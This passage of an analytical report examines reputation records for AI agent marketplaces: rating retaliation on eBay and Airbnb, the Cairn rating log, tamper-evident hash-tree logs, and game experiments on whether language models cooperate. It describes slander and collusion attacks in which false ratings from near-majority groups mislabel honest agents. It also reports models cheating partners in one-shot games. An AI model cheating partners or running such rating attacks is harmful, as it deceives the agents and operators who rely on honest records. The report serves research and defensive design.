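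A trader with an unpaid judgment may bribe the law merchant to conceal it. Milgrom and colleagues suspect that this is the most difficult kind of corruption to prevent, and they leave the problem unresolved.

In the dataset sale, an honest answer from the record-keeper leaves such a seller with nothing. A false answer lets the seller cheat the buyer and ignore the new judgment too, for a gain of 2.99 after the query fee. The record-keeper collects only 0.02 from the two queries, so the seller could give it much more than that and still profit. The victim here is the buyer, who believes the seller is in good standing, whereas the victim in the extortion case knew about the threat and could walk away.

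The prospect of future fees might keep the record-keeper honest. If it handles 1,000 sales a round, it collects 20 in fees, and at a delta of 0.8 its future fees are worth 80. If everyone would leave after an exposure, it would lose by taking even the full 2.99 when each bribe carried more than about a 4% chance of being exposed. A record-keeper with ten sales a round has future fees worth only 0.8, so it would take the bribe even if exposure were certain.

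A marketplace that keeps its own ratings may want to hide bad ones even if nobody bribes it. In *Safety Reviews on Airbnb*, Culotta, Jin and colleagues studied reviews that mention whether a listing's neighbourhood is safe, using data from five large American cities. Such reviews reduced bookings. Their simulations suggest that removing all of them would hurt guests but increase revenue from reservations. These results estimate Airbnb's incentive to hide the reviews, but do not show that it hid any.

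### Buyers who feared a bad rating in return

Even an honest record-keeper depends on what traders tell it. eBay learned this when it let buyers and sellers rate each other and showed each rating immediately. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) analysed about 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007.

About 70% of buyers and about 70% of sellers left a rating. Both did so in 64% of transactions, compared with the 49% expected if they had decided independently. Sellers often waited for the buyer to rate first. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. When both ratings were negative, neutral or later withdrawn, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving one.

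Retaliating gave a seller something to bargain with, because eBay would remove ratings if both sides agreed to withdraw them. Sellers also had good reason to fight a first bad rating. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu found that a typical seller's weekly sales growth fell from 7% to -7% after its first negative rating, and that later negative ratings had much less effect.

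Many unhappy eBay buyers apparently kept quiet. Two thirds of rated users had a perfect record. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions, but in a smaller American sample buyers left a problematic rating in only 1.4%. On MercadoLivre in Brazil, which hid both parties' ratings for 21 days after a sale, buyers left a problematic rating in 18.7% of transactions, though they may also have had more to complain about.

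In May 2005, RentACoder, an online market for programming work, began hiding ratings until both sides had submitted theirs or two weeks had passed. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Average ratings did not change significantly, though programmers received fewer of them. At eBay, fear of retaliation had discouraged complaints, but the hope of a good rating in return had encouraged people to report successful sales.

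### eBay's change of rules in 2008

In 2007 eBay added ratings that only buyers could give. It published them as averages, so sellers couldn't tell who had marked them down (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016). In May 2008 it stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings. A seller could then only praise a buyer or leave no rating, as Hilden explained in *EBay's Decision to Take Away Sellers' Ability to Rate Buyers* (2008) when the plan became public.

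Two research teams found that the market improved once buyers could complain safely, but they disagree about why. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, attribute 49% to 77% of the improvement to poor sellers leaving or losing market share, and the rest to sellers giving better service. Klein and colleagues found no increase in the number of sellers leaving, and argue that sellers improved because that cost them less than quitting. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team counted, since a poor seller can lose market share without leaving. The finding they share is more useful to a record-keeper than the question of which explanation is right.

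Letting only buyers complain suited eBay because buyers paid first and had few ways to cheat, and it would suit the simplest x402 sales for the same reason. But if a buyer might resell the file, the seller needs to be able to complain too, so each side should report before seeing the other's report.

### Simultaneous disclosure on Airbnb

*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) describes a randomised experiment that Airbnb began in May 2014 to test this arrangement. Reviews for one group of hosts and their guests appeared immediately, as before, while each review in the other group stayed hidden until both host and guest had written one or the review period had ended.

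Hiding the reviews reduced retaliation. Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings. Reviews also became slightly more critical overall. The share of guests giving five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of their reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. People wrote more reviews, probably in part because they wanted to see what the other side had written.

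These changes were small, and according to Fradkin and colleagues they did not reduce adverse selection, in which bad hosts or guests stay in the market. Fear of retaliation was evidently not the main reason for Airbnb's high ratings. Even so, Airbnb adopted the new system for everyone that July, with a 14-day limit, VentureBeat's *Airbnb tweaks review system so guests don't fear retaliation from hosts* reported.

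AI agents could use the same system without trusting the record-keeper to hide the first report. Each side would first send a hash of its report, again with a secret random number added. Once the record-keeper had both hashes, each side would reveal its text, and anyone could check that it matched its hash. Programs won't file reports out of curiosity, but an operator can instruct its agents to file one after every sale.

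### Missing reviews and bought ones

Airbnb guests reviewed 69% of their stays. To learn about the others, Airbnb offered some guests who had not written a review a $25 coupon to write one. Holtz and Fradkin report that the offer raised the review rate among these guests by more than half, and that the share of five-star reviews was eight percentage points lower. Dissatisfied guests had been more likely to say nothing, so a record-keeper should not count silence as approval.

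Airbnb paid for reviews whether they were positive or negative, but sellers who pay for reviews want praise. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The sellers' ratings rose briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, their ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

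eBay's design offered a cheaper way to look trustworthy. Its main score counted ratings earned as a buyer and as a seller equally, so a future seller could first collect praise by making small purchases and paying on time. Cabral and Hortacsu's model predicts that better sellers gain most from doing this, so the practice isn't always deceptive. But paying promptly says little about whether somebody will deliver correct data. A record should show which role its holder played in each dealing.

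### Cairn, a shared rating log for AI agents

Human reviewers also stay silent because writing takes effort. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a system that reduces this effort by having software write the reviews. Cairn collects ratings of data sources, tools and other agents. An add-on for the programming agent Claude Code passes each tool call and part of its result to a small AI model, which writes a rating with reasons. Other agents can look up a service's score before using it.

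For each service, Cairn keeps a total for good evidence, a, and another for bad evidence, b, which both start at 1. A rating has a score s between 0 and 1 and a weight w, which is 1 for direct use. It adds w × s to a and w × (1 − s) to b. Whatever a total holds above its starting value halves every three days. Cairn then works out an answer to each query:

- The amount of evidence is n = a + b − 2.
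- The confidence is c = n/(n + 3).
- The score is c × a/(a + b) + (1 − c) × 0.5.

A service with no ratings scores 0.5 with a confidence of 0. One rating of 0 lowers that score only to 0.458, so a single malicious report does little harm. Ten such ratings on the same day have a larger effect, but it soon fades if no more arrive:

| Days since ten ratings of 0 | Evidence n | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
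| 0 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Rapid forgetting makes sense for a service that breaks and gets repaired. It does little to deter a seller that cheats on purpose, because after nine days away the seller's score is close to a newcomer's. Cairn also omits services with a confidence below 0.3 from its recommendations, so by then the seller would drop out of them as an unknown.

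### How the log performed against dishonest agents

Chard and colleagues ran simulations, each repeated 100 times, to test whether the scoring would identify agents that always gave wrong answers. In every round an agent chose a partner, used its service and rated it. The researchers measured success with F1, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of offenders caught, and is 1 for a perfect result.

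| How agents chose partners | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| With a probability proportional to the partner's score | 0.94 |
| Only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

The strict filter did worst because it stopped new evidence from coming in. After a few bad ratings, a lying agent's score falls below 0.5 and nobody uses that agent again. There are then no new reports, and the old ratings lose half their weight every three days, so the record never becomes strong enough to establish that the agent is a liar.

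Agents using the filter were avoiding liars, so a score of 0.07 doesn't mean that liars cheated everyone. The harm probably falls on honest newcomers. An agent with no ratings has a confidence of 0, so the filter rejects it just as it rejects a liar whose bad ratings have faded. A marketplace could keep collecting evidence by making occasional test purchases, which would cost little at one or two cents a file. The law merchant's record avoids this problem because an unpaid judgment stays valid even if nobody trades with the debtor again.

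False ratings were a more serious threat. Some simulated agents rated all other agents 0. Almost no honest agent got a bad label while these slanderers were a minority, but nearly all did as the slanderers approached half the population. Groups that praised their own members and slandered outsiders also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority.

A dividing line at 0.5 would explain the suddenness. With plenty of evidence, an honest agent's average rating equals the share of its raters who are honest, so it falls from above the line to below it as that share drops from 60% to 40%. Where new names are easy to get, one operator can create a dishonest majority.

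Chard and colleagues also tried the rating method on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An AI model rated three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. About 73% of the agents had an average rating above 0.65, and 10% were below 0.35. The ratings had almost no relation to popularity. Their correlation with upvotes was 0.03, and the median "karma", Moltbook's own score, was 117 for the low-rated group and 116 for the high-rated one.

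A second AI model rated 3,306 of the comments and largely agreed with the first (correlation 0.85). But the two models may share biases, and neither assessed whether an agent had kept a promise. Most of the poorly rated comments were low-effort or self-promoting, not malicious. The study is good evidence that popularity is a poor substitute for judging quality, but weaker evidence that the ratings would identify a dishonest seller.

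A warning can be hard to find even when somebody has written one. Given a description of a task, Cairn's search listed the service an agent had used among its top five results 72% of the time for most services, but only 34% of the time for services with mostly bad ratings. A buyer should therefore look up the seller by name, and should not assume that a seller is safe because a search turns up no warnings.

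### How a log can prove that nobody has altered it

Cairn only adds to its log of ratings, and its developers can recompute every score from the log. But the owner of an ordinary database can change old entries, so outsiders need a way to detect changes. Websites have used a working solution for more than a decade.

When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate from a company, called a certificate authority, that vouches that the site is genuine. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and somebody used them to spy on people in Iran. Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, which publishes certificates in logs that anyone can inspect. Chrome and Apple's Safari have required it for new certificates since 2018.

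These logs use a hash tree. In a log with eight entries, the record-keeper computes a hash of each entry, h1 to h8. It then hashes them in pairs, so that h1 and h2 produce h12, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Changing one letter in any entry changes the root. The record-keeper signs the root, together with the time and the number of entries, and publishes it. Readers can then check two things.

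**Proof of inclusion.** To show a buyer that the third entry is in the log, the record-keeper sends the entry along with h4, h12 and h5678. The buyer hashes the entry to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h34 with h12 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. The result should equal the signed root. The record-keeper sends only three hashes here, and would send about 20 for a log of a million entries.

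**Proof of consistency.** Yesterday the log had only its first four entries, so its root was h1234. Today the record-keeper sends h5678, and a reader who kept yesterday's root combines the two. If the result equals today's root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. The record-keeper must send a few more hashes if the earlier log stopped partway through a group.

A dishonest record-keeper could still maintain two logs, one for a single buyer and one for everybody else, and each would pass both checks. Outside witnesses can prevent this by storing the latest root they have seen, demanding a proof of consistency before accepting a new one, and then signing it. Buyers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. If two conflicting roots appear, the record-keeper's signature on both proves its dishonesty.

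Certificate Transparency has relied mainly on outsiders who download whole logs and check them. In 2021 a single wrong bit in a log run by the company DigiCert left the log's root hash inconsistent with its entries. An outside monitor noticed, and DigiCert had to replace the log. There was no sign of fraud, but the case showed that outsiders can detect an error as small as one bit.

### Catching the bribed record-keeper

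A tamper-evident log makes the bribed record-keeper more likely to be exposed. Once witnesses have signed a root that covers a judgment, the record-keeper cannot quietly delete it, but could still try to leave a judgment out from the start. Certificate logs address this problem by issuing a signed receipt that commits them to adding the certificate within a fixed time, usually a day. A cheated buyer with such a receipt for a judgment could prove that the entry was missing.

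The record-keeper could also enter the judgment correctly and then lie when a buyer asks about the seller. The buyer wants to know that the seller has no unpaid judgments, but a proof of inclusion shows only that an entry is present. The buyer could check by reading the whole log, but few would do that much work for a one-cent file. The record-keeper can instead keep a second hash tree in which each operator has one fixed place. It can then prove what that place contains, or that it is empty. WhatsApp uses a related design to let people check one another's encryption keys. Witnesses still have to confirm that the second tree agrees with the log.

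None of this shows that an entry is true. A certificate log accepts false certificates as readily as genuine ones, but it lets the real owner of the website see a false one and object. Likewise, a slanderer's false complaint about a data seller would stay in the log unaltered. The record-keeper can add an entry that cancels the complaint, and should calculate standings from both entries. If it must delete the complaint's text, it can keep the hash, and the tree will still pass its checks.

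### Entries that both sides have signed

Requiring both parties' signatures stops strangers from making up dealings. In eBay's first years, any member could comment on any other, even if they had never traded, but eBay ended this in 1999 and 2000. Signed agreements give an automated market the same protection, because anyone who wants to post a false complaint must first persuade the victim to trade.

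The signatures have to come early, as the Champagne wardens' seals did, because a seller that has delivered invented prices will not sign an entry that admits it. In the dataset sale, both sides could sign the terms before the buyer pays, and the seller could sign a hash of the file when sending it. The buyer could then sign a receipt for that hash.

Whoever signs last can refuse to sign. If the buyer receives the file and doesn't sign, the log looks the same as if the file had never arrived. Sending the file through the marketplace would solve this problem, because the marketplace could record the delivery itself. Signatures also don't protect against two parties who agree to lie, such as an operator trading with itself under two names.

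| What one side claims | What signed entries can settle | What a judge still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **"We never made that deal"** | Both sides signed the terms | Nothing, unless somebody stole a signing key |
| **"The file never arrived"** | The buyer signed a receipt, or the marketplace recorded the delivery | Whom to believe if neither happened |
| **"The prices were out of date"** | Which file the seller sent and what it had promised | Whether the prices were wrong |
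| **"Our data supplier made the mistake"** | Nothing about fault | Whether the seller should pay anyway |
| **"The buyer resold the data"** | The buyer promised not to | Whether the copy came from this buyer |

Signatures settle the simplest disputes, which lowers C, the cost of an appeal. A program could handle the disputes in the third row, but those in the fourth and fifth may need an expensive human judge. A marketplace might do better to set a rule for them in advance, such as making sellers responsible for their suppliers' mistakes.

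The judge might also be corrupt. A hash tree can't detect a false verdict, but the log can preserve the signed terms and the file that the judge saw. The marketplace could then send a random sample of cases to a second judge who doesn't know the first one's decision. If it sampled one case in 20, a judge who sold a verdict would face a 5% chance of review. That is slightly more than the 4% that would make the bribe in the earlier example unprofitable for a record-keeper with 1,000 sales a round.

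## Do AI agents cooperate when they are shown each other's records?

Even a record that nobody can falsify is useless unless it changes how agents behave. Theory shows that rational players could use records to reward honesty, but not that any particular AI model will. Researchers have begun to test whether language models do this by showing them their partners' past actions and counting how often the models cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means being honest.

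Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared records with other ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. They also gave the actions neutral labels, to discourage models from repeating what they had read about famous games. The models made over 50,000 decisions in four main games:

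- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players, with g = 1 and l = 1.
- **Public goods.** Each of three players can keep a point or pay it into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both get the lower one, plus 2 for the seller who named it and minus 2 for the other.
- **Trust.** An investor decides whether to hand over more money, and a second player decides whether to share the returns. Neither sees the other's choice first.

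In the versions with records, agents met a randomly chosen partner each round and were told there was an 80% chance of another round. Each agent saw its own last three rounds of play and its partner's. A longer record also showed how the earlier partners in those rounds had played before, and how their own partners had played.

The researchers compared these records with three other arrangements. In the first, agents kept the same partner. In the second, they could let a mediator choose for them. The mediator was a program whose rule all the agents knew. Under a good rule, it cooperates if both agents delegate and cheats if only one does. In the third, agents could sign a contract that attached payments to actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a charge of more than 1 for cheating makes cooperating the better choice. The agents proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts themselves.

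The table puts the results on one scale, where 0 is the payoff if everyone always cheats and 1 is the payoff if everyone always cooperates. The scores for single games are calculated from the average payoffs in the paper.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One game, no record** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
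| **Short record** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| **Longer chain of records** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| **Same partner** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| **Mediator** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| **Contract** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each honest choice adds one point to the pair's total, so the score equals the share of honest choices, weighted toward early rounds. The short record raised this share from about 10% to 41%. Most of that 10% came from GPT-4o, because the newer models almost always cheated when they played only once.

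Showing agents each other's records did not increase cooperation in the traveler's dilemma and increased it only a little in the public goods game. In the first round of these two games, before there was any record to read, all the models except the Gemini ones undercut or kept their money between 50% and 100% of the time. They evidently didn't expect a good record to be worth the money they would give up to earn it. Punishment is also difficult in public goods games, because a player who stops paying into the pool hurts the member who contributes as well as the one who doesn't.

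### How the models treated a good record

The models punished partners who had cheated in the previous round by cheating them 80% to 100% of the time. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

If this held in a real market, an agent could get better treatment by discarding a good record and returning under a new name. The experiment is limited evidence for this, because partners had no history only in the first round. The models may simply have become less cooperative as the game went on.

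In this prisoner's dilemma, mild favouritism towards honest partners is not enough to make honesty worthwhile. Honesty lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, and a partner's honesty raises it by 2. Suppose an honest entry makes each of the next three partners more likely to be honest by the same amount. At a continuation factor of 0.8, those three rounds are worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 rounds today, so the entry makes up for the agent's loss if it raises each partner's chance of honesty by about 26 percentage points. If partners look only at the latest entry, it affects only the next partner and must raise that partner's chance of honesty by 63 points.

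### Whether the theory predicts this failure

With g and l equal, first-order records can't support honesty in a strict equilibrium. This theorem probably doesn't explain the poor result, because the models appear to have seen more than their partners' own actions. In the example of the longer record that Tewolde and colleagues print, each line gives both sides' actions and points. Their proof that the short record can support cooperation also assumes that agents see both sides' actions, so the short record appears to be second-order.

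Agents could then have sustained honesty with a simple rule: refuse to cooperate only with a partner that had cheated an honest agent in the last three rounds, and expect that partner to cheat too. An agent that cheated would gain 1 and lose 1.95, so honesty would be a strict equilibrium.

Tewolde and colleagues' proof for the short record uses a harsher rule, under which agents cooperate only if every visible dealing on both sides was fully cooperative. An agent that punishes a cheat therefore spoils its own record, so its next partner cheats it, and the cheating spreads. This does no harm if every agent follows the rule from the start, but it would quickly destroy cooperation if some didn't. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes worked out the best action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

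Tewolde and colleagues point out that always cheating remains an equilibrium under every arrangement they tested, so a score of 0.32 doesn't contradict their theorem. The models may also have ignored half of the record and judged partners only by what those partners had done, in which case the theorem on first-order records would apply after all. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Milinski and co-authors in which such first-order rules explained people's behaviour better than standing did.

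### Why records did worse than the alternatives

One possible explanation is that models handle long histories badly. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this, and conclude that information about partners' partners did more harm than good. But almost two thirds of the gap between the two kinds of record comes from the trust game. They also varied the settings in the prisoner's dilemma, and there the short record had no consistent advantage:

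| Rounds shown | Chance of another round | Short record | Longer chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Showing two rounds worked better than showing three, but showing four was no worse than showing three. The models used records well when they had no temptation to cheat. In a fifth game, the stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. Agents averaged 3.67 points out of 5 without a record, 4.96 with the short record and 4.89 with the longer one. The two results with records were the best of any arrangement, so difficulty reading the records can't be the main reason for the failures in the other games.

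The short record also worked less well when another round was more likely, even though future partners matter more in that case. The scoring may explain part of this. Later rounds count for less, so the first round makes up about 30% of the score when the probability of another round is 0.7, but only 10% to 13% when it is 0.9. If cooperation starts high and then falls, the score will be lower at 0.9 even if the agents behave the same way.

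The lack of an agreed rule for judging records is a more convincing explanation. The prompt showed agents what their partners had done, but didn't tell them which acts to hold against them. GPT-5.2 classified the reasons models gave for their decisions, and with records, 58% of decisions involved doubts about other players' intentions or strategies, while none appealed to reciprocity. An agent that doesn't know how others will read its record can't know whether they will reward honesty. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Hilbe and co-authors found in 2018 that well-known rules for assigning reputations can become unstable when observers have different information. CoopEval's agents each judged their partners separately, so they could disagree even about the same facts.

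The instruction to maximise points helps explain why newer models cheated in single games. It doesn't explain why records did worse than a fixed partner or a contract, since every prompt included it. The instruction also makes the experiment more useful for this report, because the purpose of a record is to give selfish agents a reason to be honest.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to the models that earned most. Scores rose to 0.99 with a fixed partner and to about 1.00 with mediators and contracts. They couldn't run this simulation for records, because an agent's result depended on a series of partners rather than on one pairing. Nobody knows whether such switching would improve a population that relies on records.

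### People in similar experiments

In Mitzkewitz and Neugebauer's experiment with people, fines raised honesty far more than published scores did, just as contracts did better than records in CoopEval. The comparison is loose, because the games differed and the human subjects could refuse to trade. But in both experiments, the most successful method automatically took money from cheats, which the law merchant can't do.

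Tewolde and colleagues contrast the models' poor results with a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and co-authors, in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. But those people were passing on help they had received from somebody else, not rewarding a recipient for a good record, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people use records better than AI models do.

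### Written messages instead of a list of actions

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) got much better results by letting agents describe one another in words. In their main game, one agent, the donor, can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 5. The partner then writes a public message about what the donor did, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. All later agents can read every message but can't see the actions themselves.

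Nine agents played 36 rounds, and no pair met twice. Each agent was a donor four times and a recipient four times, so nobody could repay a favour directly. The prompts again told agents to care only about their own points. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs for each. The table gives the share of donors who helped:

| Model | No messages | Messages | Messages, with a known last round |
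|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning** | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| **Kimi K2** | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1, chat** | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Messages raised the average from about 6% to 86%, though results for some models varied widely between runs. All the games stopped after 36 rounds, but in the first two columns the prompt said that play would continue indefinitely. In the last column, the prompt announced the final round, and most models stopped helping. They had apparently been helping because they expected to benefit later from a good reputation. GPT-4o mini helped almost as often as before, which suggests that its behaviour depended less on incentives.

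Other experiments had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. Zhu and colleagues argue that such models respond more closely to incentives, so they cooperate when a good reputation benefits them and cheat when it doesn't. In one example, the DeepSeek reasoning model wrote that refusing to help would save it 1 point but lose it later gifts of 5 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused on the grounds that its current choice could not affect its future, even though its partner was about to write a public message about it.

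### Why the two experiments gave different results

The messages are one of several differences between the experiments. Zhu and colleagues also set a much easier test. In units of the gain from mutual help, g and l are both 0.25 in their game, compared with 1 in CoopEval. Their continuation factor is 0.99, compared with 0.8 in CoopEval.

They also ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same g, l and continuation factor, in which a permanently good record is worth as much as 99 honest dealings, or about 400 times the gain from cheating once. In CoopEval it is worth four honest dealings, or four times the gain from cheating. Even with the stronger incentive in their prisoner's dilemma, messages didn't always lead to cooperation. The DeepSeek reasoning model always cooperated, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated only 23% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 17%.

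In Zhu and colleagues' study, the agents in each group also appear to have run on the same model, whereas CoopEval mixed models. Copies of one model are more likely than different models to interpret a message the same way. Zhu and colleagues' prompts gave more guidance too, asking each agent whether departing from its plan would improve its total expected payoff.

A further test suggests that the wording of the messages helped. Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Telling them that 1 meant good and 0 meant bad raised cooperation, but several models still cooperated less than they had with full messages. This supports the view that CoopEval's agents lacked a common rule for judging partners.

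Free text can also explain why an agent refused to help. This matters for Zhu and colleagues' proof that messages can sustain cooperation, in which donors help anyone whom no message has accused of refusing, and recipients report truthfully what each donor did. A donor that refuses to help a known cheat then gets a bad report, as agent Y did after refusing to be honest with W, so it would do better to help the cheat. The public messages contain enough information for agents to apply the standing rule and ignore such refusals, but the proof doesn't use that information.

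### False messages and a simulated market

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of false messages by adding two attackers who never helped, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents compared the messages with their own experience, gradually stopped helping the attackers, and so still earned more than them. But two attackers were a small minority, and in Cairn's simulations slander succeeded only when slanderers made up nearly half the population.

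*The Reciprocity Gradient* cites a 2007 experiment by Sommerfeld and co-authors in which people acted on gossip about others even when it was noisy.

Zhu and colleagues' simulated market is the closest of these experiments to the dataset sale. A seller chooses high or low quality, and a buyer orders a customised product, orders a standard one or refuses to buy. The buyer then writes a public message about the seller. The agents did better overall with these messages than without them. Buyers could refuse to buy, so they never had to punish a seller by cheating.

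### Earlier work on reputation among language models

An earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), also used a giving game in which agents received information about their partners' past choices. Each model played only with copies of itself, and agents saw only what their partner and its earlier partners had done in the previous round. The game had a fixed end, so in equilibrium selfish agents had no reason to give. Cooperation in such a game therefore can't show that records give selfish agents a reason to be honest.

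Ren and co-authors built a reputation system for language-model agents in *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* (2025). Zhu and colleagues object that the experiment started with some altruistic agents, so it is hard to tell whether reputation would have been enough to make selfish ones cooperate. Their own experiment has no fixed end and no altruists, and CoopEval adds mixed populations. Together, the newer studies show that selfish models can respond to reputation, but that showing them past actions often isn't enough to produce cooperation.

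*SODE* (2026) describes a way to separate two things that these experiments combine, which are how a model responds to a partner's reputation and whether it behaves better when others can observe it. To test the first, the model plays a single prisoner's dilemma with a stranger after seeing a short history and the stranger's public score, which may be high, medium or low. The test measures how much more often the model cooperates with strangers who have high scores. A selfish player should cheat whatever the score is, because the two won't play again, so any difference would reflect a habit or preference and not a calculation about future dealings.

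### Records and agents that remain untested

None of these experiments used a record like the law merchant's, which contains only unpaid judgments. CoopEval gave agents raw actions to interpret, and Zhu and colleagues gave them the opinions of people who had been helped or refused. The single digit also came from the recipient, and no judge decided whether the complaint was fair. If a judge reduced each record to one word, agents would not have to work out their own rules for interpreting it, so they might cooperate more than they did with either kind of record. But they would have less information to go on if the judge made mistakes.

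Agents couldn't appeal against a bad entry either. Zhu and colleagues tested a version in which donors could describe their own actions, truthfully or not, and most models still cooperated. This let an accused agent give its side, but nobody decided who was right or removed false accusations. An offender also couldn't clear its name by paying damages. CoopEval's contracts included payments, but these were automatic once everyone had signed.

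The results may not hold for newer models. The newest models in CoopEval date from 2025, and those in Zhu and colleagues' experiment are older. Cooperation has already changed between models, since GPT-4o cooperated in about half of CoopEval's single games other than public goods, while its successors almost never did.

An AI instance differs most from a merchant in that it may end after one sale, with no past or future of its own, and its good or bad entries go on its operator's record. The experiments did not test this either. Their prompts told each agent that it had a past and probably a future, and that it should maximise its points over the whole game. Researchers could instead give each decision to a new instance, tell it that it will not play again, and add the entry to the record of an operator whose later instances will inherit it. Varying whether the prompt mentions the operator's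 future business would show whether a record can influence an agent that has nothing of its own to lose.
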